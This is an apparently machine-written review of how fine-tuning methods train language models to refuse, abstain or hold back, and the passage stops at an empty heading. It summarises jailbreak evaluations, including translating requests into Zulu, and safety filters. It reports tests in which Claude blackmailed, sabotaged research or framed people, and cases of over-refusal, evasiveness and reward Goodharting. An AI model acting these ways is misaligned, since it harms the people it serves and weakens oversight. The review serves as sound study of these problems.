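# How different fine-tuning methods teach language models to hold back what they can do

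## What it means to train a model to refrain

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text and writes by choosing tokens one after another. Developers first train it on a vast body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and skill. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training with much smaller sets of examples, comparisons or scores until it behaves as an assistant should. Most fine-tuning teaches the model to do things, such as follow instructions. Some of it teaches restraint, which is trained behaviour in which a model does not do something it could do or attempt. A model shows restraint when it declines to write malware, or when it says "I don't know" instead of guessing.

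A model's restraint shows its disposition, meaning what it tends to do in a given situation, but not what it is able to do. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe fine-tuning as selecting a model's "desired responses and behavior from its very wide knowledge and abilities". In their example, a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers.

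Some evidence for this distinction comes from models' internal activations. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) took pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied activations from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, and recorded which copies pushed the model's verdict from "false" towards "true". The resulting maps of where the model stores the facts were almost the same before and after fine-tuning, with correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 for Llama-3.1-8B. But fine-tuning did change the "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and on harmless requests. The facts were simple and the models small, and finding a fact in the same place does not show that the model keeps a usable skill, so the result supports the distinction but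 doesn't prove it for every kind of ability.

The same gap can appear without any attack on the model. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy questions. The models answered correctly 98.2% of the time, but only 63.5% of the time when they had access to a tool that the questions did not need. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. For instance, it correctly identified an anemometer without the tool, but when given a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope raised the answer rate by up to 45.6 percentage points. Paturi and colleagues did not trace the missing answers to any particular training, so the results show ability without the disposition to use it, but not necessarily trained restraint.

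### Four kinds of restraint

Refusal means declining a request because fulfilling it would be harmful or against policy, as when a user asks how to get into a neighbour's email account and the model says no. Abstention means declining to answer because the model does not know or because the question has no answer. If a user asks what their grandmother cooked on her wedding day, for example, the model says it cannot know. Hedging means answering while stating doubt, in words or as a probability, as when a model says a rash is "probably" heat rash or puts the chance at 70%. Withholding means keeping back particular knowledge or skill while otherwise helping. For example, a chemistry tutor might explain how fertiliser feeds plants but leave out how to turn it into an explosive.

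The literature does not use these words uniformly. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), counts both refusals of harmful requests and expressions of uncertainty as abstention. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) note in *XSTest* that refusals typically use "cannot" to mean "will not", so the wording of a reply is a poor guide to why the model declined.

Refusal and abstention may also share internal mechanisms. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. A set might include one prompt about a person who does not exist, which calls for abstention, and another about a real person's private details, which calls for refusal. Each had a near-identical counterpart that the model should answer. In six models, the internal shift from answering to abstaining pointed in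 much the same direction as the shift from answering to refusing (a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer of closest agreement, where 1 means identical). A simple classifier trained to distinguish refusal prompts from their answerable counterparts was also 80–86% accurate on the abstention prompts, but one trained on abstention prompts was only 58–63% accurate on the refusal prompts, where chance is 50%. Training a model to refuse could therefore plausibly make it abstain more too, though a classifier's accuracy does not establish that.

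### Trained restraint and separate filters

A filter can also restrain a model from outside. It is a separate program, usually a classifier, that reads the request, the response or the model's internal activations and stops the exchange when it detects misuse. It does not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block work in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity. When its classifiers flag a request, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the reply, according to an announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*; more than 95% of sessions involved no such handover. If a user asks Fable 5 about a virus and Opus 4.8 replies, the answer doesn't show what Fable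 5 can do.

Testers run into the same trouble. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a benchmarking company, published two sets of scores for Fable 5. One set included the fallback answers and the other counted every refusal as a failure, so neither measures the unfiltered model.

Companies add filters because trained refusal alone does not reliably stop jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Claude alone blocked only 14% of advanced jailbreak attempts, while over 95% were blocked with the company's first filter system in place. A later design, described in Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, runs a low-compute probe over the model's activations on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++*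 (2026) reports that this system refused 0.05% of production traffic. Like trained refusal, filters can block benign uses, and Anthropic expects the classifiers on the later Fable 5.1 to continue blocking some.

When a commercial product refuses a request, an outside observer may not be able to tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter. Researchers can avoid this problem by using models with downloadable weights, which they can run without a filter.

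### What each training method pushes up and down

Let $x$ be the prompt about the neighbour's email. Suppose a model, before any training in restraint, gives probability 0.60 to *comply*, 0.10 to *refuse*, and 0.30 to all other responses. The figures are invented, and each response counts as a single token to keep the arithmetic short.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss (the quantity that training makes smaller) is

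$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before the $t$-th. If the example is *refuse*, the loss starts at $-\log 0.10 = 2.30$ and falls to 0.69 once *refuse* reaches 0.50. *Comply* appears nowhere in the formula. Probabilities sum to one, so something must lose what *refuse* gains, but the loss does not single out *comply* as the loser. This matters in practice. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model on only the preferred responses from a set of human comparisons, and the rejected responses became more probable as well. The model had learned the general style of the dialogues, which good and bad responses share.

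Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from an SFT model. The model writes pairs of responses, people choose the better of each pair, and a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$, learns to score responses accordingly:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\right].$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the data, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response's score pulls ahead. The language model then writes fresh responses, and training maximises

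$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right].$$

In this formula, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model in training has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

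The best possible solution multiplies each response's old probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If the reward model gives *refuse* a score of 2 and everything else 0, then with $\beta = 1$, *refuse* ends at 0.45 and *comply* at 0.37. With $\beta = 0.5$, they end at 0.86 and 0.09. The same scores can therefore produce a model that refuses less than half the time or one that usually refuses. The model being trained also writes the responses that are scored. At first it complies in six of ten attempts, and those attempts get low scores. If it writes a response that no dataset contains, such as a refusal that points to the provider's account-recovery page, the reward model can score that too.

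Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the RLHF objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above so that the language model's own probabilities, relative to the reference model, play the part of the reward. This leaves one loss over a fixed set of preference pairs. Let $h_\theta(y)$ be the logarithm of how many times more probable a response is under the model in training than under the reference model:

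$$h_\theta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

DPO then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Each training step pushes *refuse* up and *comply* down, and pushes harder on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. But the loss depends only on the ratio between the two. At the start the model equals its reference, and the loss is 0.69 whatever the probabilities. With $\beta = 1$, if *refuse* rises to 0.30 and *comply* falls to 0.30, the loss drops to 0.15. The loss is also 0.15 if both fall to 0.05 and the other 0.90 goes to unrelated text, even though the model then refuses less often than it did before training. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that DPO also has no explicit signal to raise the probability of a good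 response that its pairs leave out. They found that the quality of the preferred responses mattered much more than that of the rejected ones, which suggests that a DPO-trained model's refusals will be about as tactful as the refusals in its data.

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a preference term to the imitation loss and does without the reference model. Hong and colleagues define the odds of a response as $P/(1-P)$, where $\log P$ is the average log-probability per token, so that long responses do not lose merely by being long. The loss is

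$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

with the SFT term applied to the preferred response and $\lambda$ as the weight of the preference. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the toy model starts at a loss of 2.57. The outcome in which both responses have probability 0.30 brings it down to 1.27, while the one in which both sink to 0.05 raises it to 3.07. The imitation term closes the loophole that DPO leaves open.

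Like RLHF, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards samples responses from the model, but it scores them with a program instead of a learned reward model. The program compares the answer to a sum with the correct number, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns a score such as 1 or 0. No program can work out by itself whether the email request deserves a refusal, so developers have to supply that judgement, for instance by labelling the prompt as harmful and rewarding any detected refusal. Training then makes *refuse* more likely and *comply* less likely, much as RLHF does. On ordinary questions, whether the model learns to abstain depends on the score given to "I don't know".

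Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, mainly changes the source of the examples and labels. A model critiques, revises and compares responses using written principles, and its judgements about harm replace those of humans.

| Method | Pushes up | Pushes down | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | *refuse* | nothing in particular | fixed examples |
| RLHF | responses that the reward model scores highly | responses that it scores poorly | the model in training |
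| DPO | *refuse* relative to *comply*, against a reference model | *comply* relative to *refuse* | fixed pairs |
| ORPO | *refuse*, both outright and relative to *comply* | *comply* relative to *refuse* | fixed pairs |
| RL with verifiable rewards | responses that pass the check | responses that fail it | the model in training |

The differences in the last column make it hard to compare methods fairly. A study that compares SFT with RLHF changes both the loss and the training text, so either could explain a difference in the results. For this reason, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) excluded methods that generate their own data when they compared training objectives in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*.

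### How researchers measure restraint

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils, so a lower rate means stronger refusal. The rate depends heavily on who or what judges whether a request was fulfilled. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time if any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% if a judge model checked for specific and convincing content. In many of the supposed successes, the model had only translated the request back into English. The rate also depends on the number of attempts. An attack with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 independent attempts. Two attack success rates are comparable only if the judge, the requests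 and the number of attempts match.

The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. For questions of knowledge, the corresponding measures are coverage, the share of questions that a model answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Either of these two measures alone can make a model look better than it is. A model that answers 80 questions out of 100 and gets 20 of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 25%. If training makes it answer only 50, with 5 wrong, its selective risk falls to 10%, but it no longer answers 30 questions, at least 15 of which it used to get right.

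Two test sets recur in this research. XSTest, from Röttger and colleagues, has 250 safe prompts that are worded like unsafe ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and 200 contrasting prompts that a model should refuse. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced StrongREJECT, which pairs 313 forbidden prompts with an automatic grader that gives a refusal zero and scores any other response by how specific and convincing it is. The score deliberately combines willingness with ability, since a useless answer helps an attacker no more than a refusal does. A low score can therefore reflect either unwillingness or inability. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks that get past a model's refusals tend to make its answers worse, so a poor answer under attack does not show that the model lacks the knowledge.

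Most studies use general benchmarks to measure what ability remains. The most common is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from dozens of school, university and professional subjects. Another is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. These benchmarks can reveal broad damage, but they are poor measures of the particular skill that the model is trained to hold back. A model could keep the same MMLU score whether or not it still knows how to break into an email account. A lower score is also ambiguous, because the model may have forgotten the answers or become reluctant to give them.

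Any case of trained restraint raises four questions. The first is whether the restraint spreads too far, to harmless requests or to questions the model could have answered. Researchers call this over-generalization, and it appears as false refusals or lost coverage. The second is whether the restraint spreads far enough. A model may refuse a request in English but fulfil it in Zulu, or abstain on trivia but guess about medicine. This under-generalization appears in the attack success rate and in selective risk. The third is what ability remains, both in general and in the area where the model holds back, whether or not the model shows it. The fourth is whether the restraint survives later training, including benign fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model on ordinary, harmless data without intending to change the restraint.

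## Anthropic's RLHF assistant and Constitutional AI

In 2022 Anthropic published two papers on training an assistant to be helpful without doing harm. In the April paper, people compared responses for both helpfulness and harm, and the resulting assistant often gave canned refusals. In the December paper, people still judged helpfulness, but a language model judged harm using written principles. Anthropic wanted an assistant that would still decline harmful requests but explain its objection.

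### How human feedback came to reward evasion

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) hired crowdworkers to chat with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion weights (52B). At each turn the worker saw two responses and chose one, and the conversation continued from there. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for help with writing, questions or plans, and chose the more helpful and honest response. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to get the model to do harm, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* response. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 for helpfulness but only 2,000 for harmlessness.

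The two sets of comparisons conflicted. A detailed plan for a robbery, for example, is both the more helpful response and the more harmful one. A preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. Training on both sets largely solved this for the preference model, but early assistants trained with it still gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure.

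Bai and colleagues attribute this to harmlessness scores being easier to raise than helpfulness scores. To score well on a harmful request, a model only has to recognise it and reply with something like "I can't answer that", whereas being helpful takes much more skill. Training raised the assistant's harmlessness scores too far, to the top of the range found in the human data, but didn't raise its helpfulness scores enough, and they stayed well within the range.

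The workers always continued from the more harmful response, which made this worse. The conversations deteriorated from turn to turn, so the data contained few examples of a good reply late in a hostile conversation. The preference model learned what an assistant should not say, but little about what a thoughtful refusal looks like. Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, and recommended that others have workers choose the best response instead of the worst. Both remedies change the data but not the RLHF objective, so the evasiveness seems to have come mostly from what the comparisons rewarded.

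The same preference models undervalued abstention. In their three most confident mistakes on a set of test pairs written by people, they scored a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. In one, a faulty account of the US Electoral College scored higher than a reply in which the assistant said it didn't know. Three examples can't establish a general tendency, but they show that a reward can favour refusal and discourage abstention at the same time.

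The training preserved general ability in large models but reduced it in smaller ones. The 13B and 52B assistants did better than the original models on most question-answering benchmarks when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about as well when it contained some. None of these benchmarks tests whether an assistant could still do the things it had learned to refuse.

### Critique, revision and AI feedback

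In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) began with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it usually complied with harmful requests. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of these, and a language model had generated the rest. The model answered each prompt, then went through four rounds of criticizing its answer and revising it in response. Each round used one of 16 principles, chosen at random, which contained one instruction for the critique and another for the revision.

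One prompt in the paper is a request for ways to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The model first advised going when the store was busy and taking small items such as candy, gum and batteries. It then criticized this answer as practical advice for committing a crime. Its first revision called stealing unethical and illegal, and suggested food banks and assistance programs for someone struggling to afford groceries. In the second round, the model called this revision "perfect" and changed almost nothing. In the third, it recommended stronger discouragement and added a plea not to commit a crime. In the fourth, it wrote that mentioning illegality might be too intense for young children, so the final version says only that stealing is wrong and can hurt people, and repeats the advice about food banks.

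Most of the improvement here came from the first revision, which Bai and colleagues found was typical. The odd change in the fourth round probably came from the random choice of principle, since one of the principles is about whether a response is suitable for young children. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Large models revised about as well without them, but small models benefited from writing a critique first.

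The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh pre-trained model on the prompts and revised answers, without the critiques. To keep it helpful, they mixed in the helpful model's responses to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

Reinforcement learning came next:

1. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt.
2. A separate feedback model read both, along with a principle drawn at random from a second set of 16. One of these asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
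3. The feedback model's probabilities for the two options became the label for the pair.
4. A preference model learned from the 182,831 comparisons made in this way, together with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.
5. The fine-tuned model then trained against the preference model's scores, exactly as in RLHF, on these prompts and almost a million more that a model had generated.

In one variant, the feedback model reasoned step by step before it chose. The method used no human labels for harm, but people still wrote the principles, the example critiques and many of the prompts, and provided the helpfulness labels.

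### Refusals that state their objection

Crowdworkers tested the assistants by chatting with two at a time and choosing the better response. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, spread over 24 versions that included 52B assistants at successive points in training and models of other sizes. Bai and colleagues turned these into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. A model that leads another by $D$ points should win a share of comparisons equal to

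$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}},$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The paper plots the scores without printing their values, so it supports a ranking but not exact margins. After SFT alone, the constitutional model was less harmful than the assistant trained only for helpfulness, but more harmful than the RLHF assistant trained on both kinds of human comparison. It was also less helpful than either. After reinforcement learning it was the least harmful of all, and it was less harmful than the RLHF assistants at a given level of helpfulness. Reasoning step by step before labelling made it slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

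In one of the paper's examples, a user asked about the best career path for a woman. The RLHF assistant said it was unable to respond, which is a plain false refusal. The constitutional assistant, which Bai and colleagues describe as "virtually never evasive", recommended any career she was passionate about and gave examples.

But the comparison somewhat favoured the constitutional assistant. For these tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The RLHF assistant was trained on earlier human comparisons, collected without that instruction, which probably rewarded evasion. It therefore lost points for behaviour that its training had encouraged. Its harmlessness score fell late in training, which Bai and colleagues attribute to growing evasiveness, but its responses continued to become less harmful on a separate scale from 0 to 4.

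Too much reinforcement learning could make the constitutionally trained assistant overly harsh, or lead it to add stock reassurance to most of its responses to harmful prompts. After correctly rejecting the claim that white people are superior, for example, it told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, meaning that the model kept raising its score after the score stopped reflecting what they wanted. The earlier evasiveness was a similar problem, since in both cases the model overused a kind of response that scored well on harmful prompts.

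They tried several remedies. They rewrote some of the principles to steer the feedback model away from "preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive" responses, and drew on all 16 principles instead of relying on one. They also made the labels less confident. Suppose the feedback model gives response A a probability $p$ of being better than response B. If the preference model fits that label exactly, the gap between its two scores is

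$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A feedback model that reasons before answering tends to be almost certain of its answer. At $p = 0.99$ the gap is 4.6, and with $\beta = 1$ the optimal RLHF solution multiplies the odds of A over B by 99. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the feedback model's probabilities to between 40% and 60%. At $p = 0.60$ the gap is 0.41 and the factor is 1.5, so the model being trained gains much less from an extreme response. They judged most of these remedies by reading samples, so it isn't clear how much each one contributed.

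### Replications on small open models

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3-8B, an open model less than a sixth the size of Anthropic's. Zhang first taught it to follow instructions, then had it critique and revise its answers to harmful questions and fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the results. For the second stage, Zhang used DPO instead of reinforcement learning, with about 5,000 pairs of responses that GPT-4o had compared according to principles. The attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests the model fulfilled, fell from 71% to 42%.

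The training also lowered the model's average score on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, from 6.05 to 5.46, or 9.8%. Most of the drop came from the second turn, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28, while the first turn lost only 0.22. MT-Bench consists of ordinary tasks, so declining toxic questions, which Zhang suggests as the cause, may explain less of the drop than another fault Zhang found. The model sometimes ended a response by repeating polite closing phrases. Zhang traced this to the first stage, in which the model learned both refusals and repetition from its own revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis.

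The data caused this failure more than the principles or the DPO loss did, and cleaning the revisions might have prevented it. Zhang concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, but the experiment tested a single size. A much stronger model also made the comparisons, so the experiment did not test pure self-improvement.

The length of the constitution seems to matter little. Bai and colleagues found that using more principles did not make the revisions noticeably less harmful, though they expected it to make the revisions more varied. *C3AI* (2025) reports that a constitution of 15 principles, selected from 58, was still effective.

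### Claude's later constitution

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has changed a great deal since then. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes the 2023 version as a list of short, precise rules that a feedback model could use to choose between responses. That version drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, among other sources. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) addresses Claude directly and argues for the values it sets out. It is over 35,000 tokens long, according to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026). As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes, the document acknowledges that rules are predictable but warns that they can "lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly".

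*Constitutional adapters* (2026) reprints a passage on human oversight that gives both a restraint and the reason for it. Claude should not undermine people's ability to correct it, even when it is confident in its own reasoning, because training is imperfect and a model might have harmful values or mistaken views that no one has noticed yet.

Askell and colleagues write that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but they are describing Anthropic's practice, not measuring the document's effect. Some outside evidence suggests that Claude has learned the text. Willison recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce an earlier version that was not in its prompt, after which Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that version's use in training.

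In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime when a fictional scenario gave it a motive and an opportunity. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often it took the harmful action, averaged over the three kinds of scenario.

| Training data | Harmful action taken |
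|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant does not take the bait | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its ethics | about 3% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

Kutasov and colleagues produced the responses with ethical reasoning by adding an instruction to the prompt while the model wrote them, then removed the instruction before training. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. These conversations are quite different from the tests, yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the tests. In the final rewrite, Claude revised each response while referring to the relevant part of the constitution.

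Anthropic researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs before its chat training. This reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. When they recast such documents as questions and answers, models recalled the constitution less accurately. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so the result doesn't show whether the restraint would survive benign fine-tuning or training aimed purely at ability.

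Other researchers can now study a similar training method on an open model. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training gpt-oss-20b first on documents about a constitution, then on answers the model had written with the constitution in its prompt, and finally with reinforcement learning in which a Claude model judged its responses against the constitution. OpenAI also trains models on written policies, using a different method.

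### Do principles generalize better than examples?

The 2022 papers can't show what caused the change in tone between Anthropic's RLHF assistant and its constitutional one, because several parts of the training changed at once. Anthropic changed who judged harm and what counted as a good response, and added a stage of SFT on revised answers. Those revisions came from a model that had never learned to be evasive, which could by itself explain much of the change. A fair test would take two copies of the same prompts and response pairs, have people label one and a model label the other using written principles, and then train a model on each copy in the same way.

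*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) comes close to this, but it compares two sets of principles. Kundu, Bai and colleagues wanted preference models that would give lower scores to responses in which an AI expresses a desire for power or self-preservation, among other traits. They trained one preference model on labels based on principles about each trait. They trained another on the same questions and response pairs, but with labels based on nine principles that all amounted to doing what is best for humanity. Any difference between the two models must therefore come from the principles.

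At 175B parameters, the general principles worked nearly as well as the specific ones on some traits. They did worst on an AI's insistence on its own identity, where the preference model chose the harmless response only about 60% of the time. On broader tests of harmlessness, which neither set was tailored to, the general principles did better than the specific ones. So a general principle can carry over to new kinds of harm, but the feedback model has to infer what it implies. Preference models smaller than 175B learned little about the traits from the general principles, though they learned to detect ordinary harm fairly well.

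Kundu and colleagues also used the same principles with response pairs written by different models. Preference models did better when the pairs came from a 6.4B model than when they came from a 175B model, perhaps because the smaller model's responses were more varied. What a model learns from the same principles can therefore depend on the examples.

The best preference model trained using general principles detected conventional harm better than one trained on human labels. But the two models learned from different prompts and responses, so the improvement may not come from using principles instead of labels.

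The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train assistants from the same starting model on the same prompts. One had a preference model that had learned only from the "best for humanity" comparisons. After about 250 steps it became evasive, and when a user asked how to protect something essential to its survival, it recommended consulting human experts. An assistant whose preference model had also learned from human helpfulness comparisons did not become evasive. Training on written principles, without human labels for harm, can therefore still produce evasion if nothing in the reward favours being useful.

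This also affected how harmless the assistants looked. The evasive assistant seemed the most harmless of the three on an absolute scale, but it did worse when crowdworkers who had been told to penalize evasion compared responses directly.

The wording of the principles can also affect false refusals. *STAR-S* (2026), which trains models to reason over safety rules, reports an experiment that removed the general rules and kept all other settings the same. Without those rules, the model refused more harmless requests, while its safety changed little. As in Constitutional AI, the rules affect the model through its training data, because changing them changes the text it learns from.

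Kutasov and colleagues provide the best evidence for teaching reasons. All the models in the table learned by SFT, and the assistant avoided the harmful action in both sets of training scenarios. The sets differed only in how the assistant responded, yet the rate fell to 3% with one and 15% with the other. A partial repeat with exactly 8,000 transcripts per set gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gap. Because both sets consisted of examples, the result supports using examples that include reasons over examples that show only the right action, but it doesn't support replacing examples with principles. The final rewrite is harder to interpret because it could have improved the responses in ways unrelated to the constitution. A rewrite done without the constitution would help separate the two effects.

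Some newer work has studied whether models can learn to follow principles that were absent from training. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained models to behave consistently with the rules they state for themselves, and consistency also improved on principles and types of request held out of training. A model could be consistent in this sense while following a bad rule. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) gives each training prompt a randomly chosen constitution, so that the model has to learn how to apply principles instead of memorizing one set.

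Even a model that applies principles well needs those principles to be clear and consistent. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests in which principles from AI companies' written guidelines conflict. They found thousands of direct contradictions or ambiguities in the guidelines, and models from different companies resolved the conflicts differently.

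## One refusal dataset, three training objectives

When Anthropic moved from human to AI feedback on harm, it changed several parts of its training at once. Nguyen and colleagues set out to vary only the training objective. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, each with three different objectives. They used the base versions, which have had no assistant training, so that earlier refusal training could not interfere.

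The three training methods were plain SFT, reasoning-augmented SFT (Ra-SFT) and ORPO. Plain SFT used 20,000 prompts with example responses. 16,000 were harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and 4,000 came from BeaverTails, a collection of sensitive questions whose responses people have labelled safe or unsafe. Ra-SFT used the same prompts, but trained the model to reason about whether each request was harmful before answering, using examples of reasoning written by GPT-4o.

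The researchers measured attack success on 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and on 420 StrongREJECT prompts, which presented each of 60 requests plainly and in six attack templates. LlamaGuard-3-8B, a safety classifier, judged the responses. To measure false refusals, the researchers searched the responses to XSTest's 250 safe prompts for stock refusal phrases. All figures are percentages.

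| Model and training | WildJailbreak attack success | StrongREJECT attack success | XSTest false refusals | MMLU (200 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 | – |
| Llama, SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 | 35.5 |
| Llama, Ra-SFT | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 | 31.5 |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 | 28.5 |
| Gemma, base | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 | – |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 | 52.5–55.0 |
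| Gemma, Ra-SFT | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 41.0–43.0 |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 | 45.0–48.0 |
| Qwen, base | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 | – |
| Qwen, SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 | 55.5–59.0 |
| Qwen, Ra-SFT | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 | 49.5–57.0 |

Plain SFT gave the worst combination of refusing safe prompts and complying with harmful ones. Llama's false refusals on XSTest rose from 6.0% to 59.6%, yet it still fulfilled almost half of the WildJailbreak requests and 65% of the StrongREJECT requests framed as role-play. The model probably learned to react to wording more than to intent, since XSTest's safe prompts contain alarming words and WildJailbreak's harmful ones have a disguised purpose.

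Reasoning helped a great deal against StrongREJECT's fixed attack templates, but hardly at all on WildJailbreak for Llama and Qwen. In one example, the Llama model reasoned that creative and persuasive content was not harmful, then wrote the requested social media posts hinting that a public figure had joined the January 6 crowd. Gemma's false refusal rate of 0.8% is reliable only if the phrase search finds refusals that come after a reasoning trace. In other experiments, the researchers had to strip out these traces before they could tell refusals from compliance.

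ORPO produced the lowest attack success rate in every case, although its lead over Ra-SFT on Qwen's StrongREJECT results is too small to mean much. Each model trained with ORPO still refused about a third of XSTest's safe prompts.

The MMLU scores are harder to interpret. The researchers recorded them only as the starting point for other experiments, and the scores are given as ranges because the code for those experiments slightly altered the models' output. They published no scores for the base models, so these figures don't show how much ability the models lost from each kind of training. With 200 questions, each score also has a margin of error of about seven points. ORPO scored lower than SFT on Llama and Gemma, and its 28.5% on Llama is close to the 25% that guessing would give. Ra-SFT did worst on Gemma and best on Qwen. The Gemma Ra-SFT model sometimes wrote out its reasoning when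 told to answer with a single letter, so it may have lost marks on questions it could answer.

### Did only the objective change?

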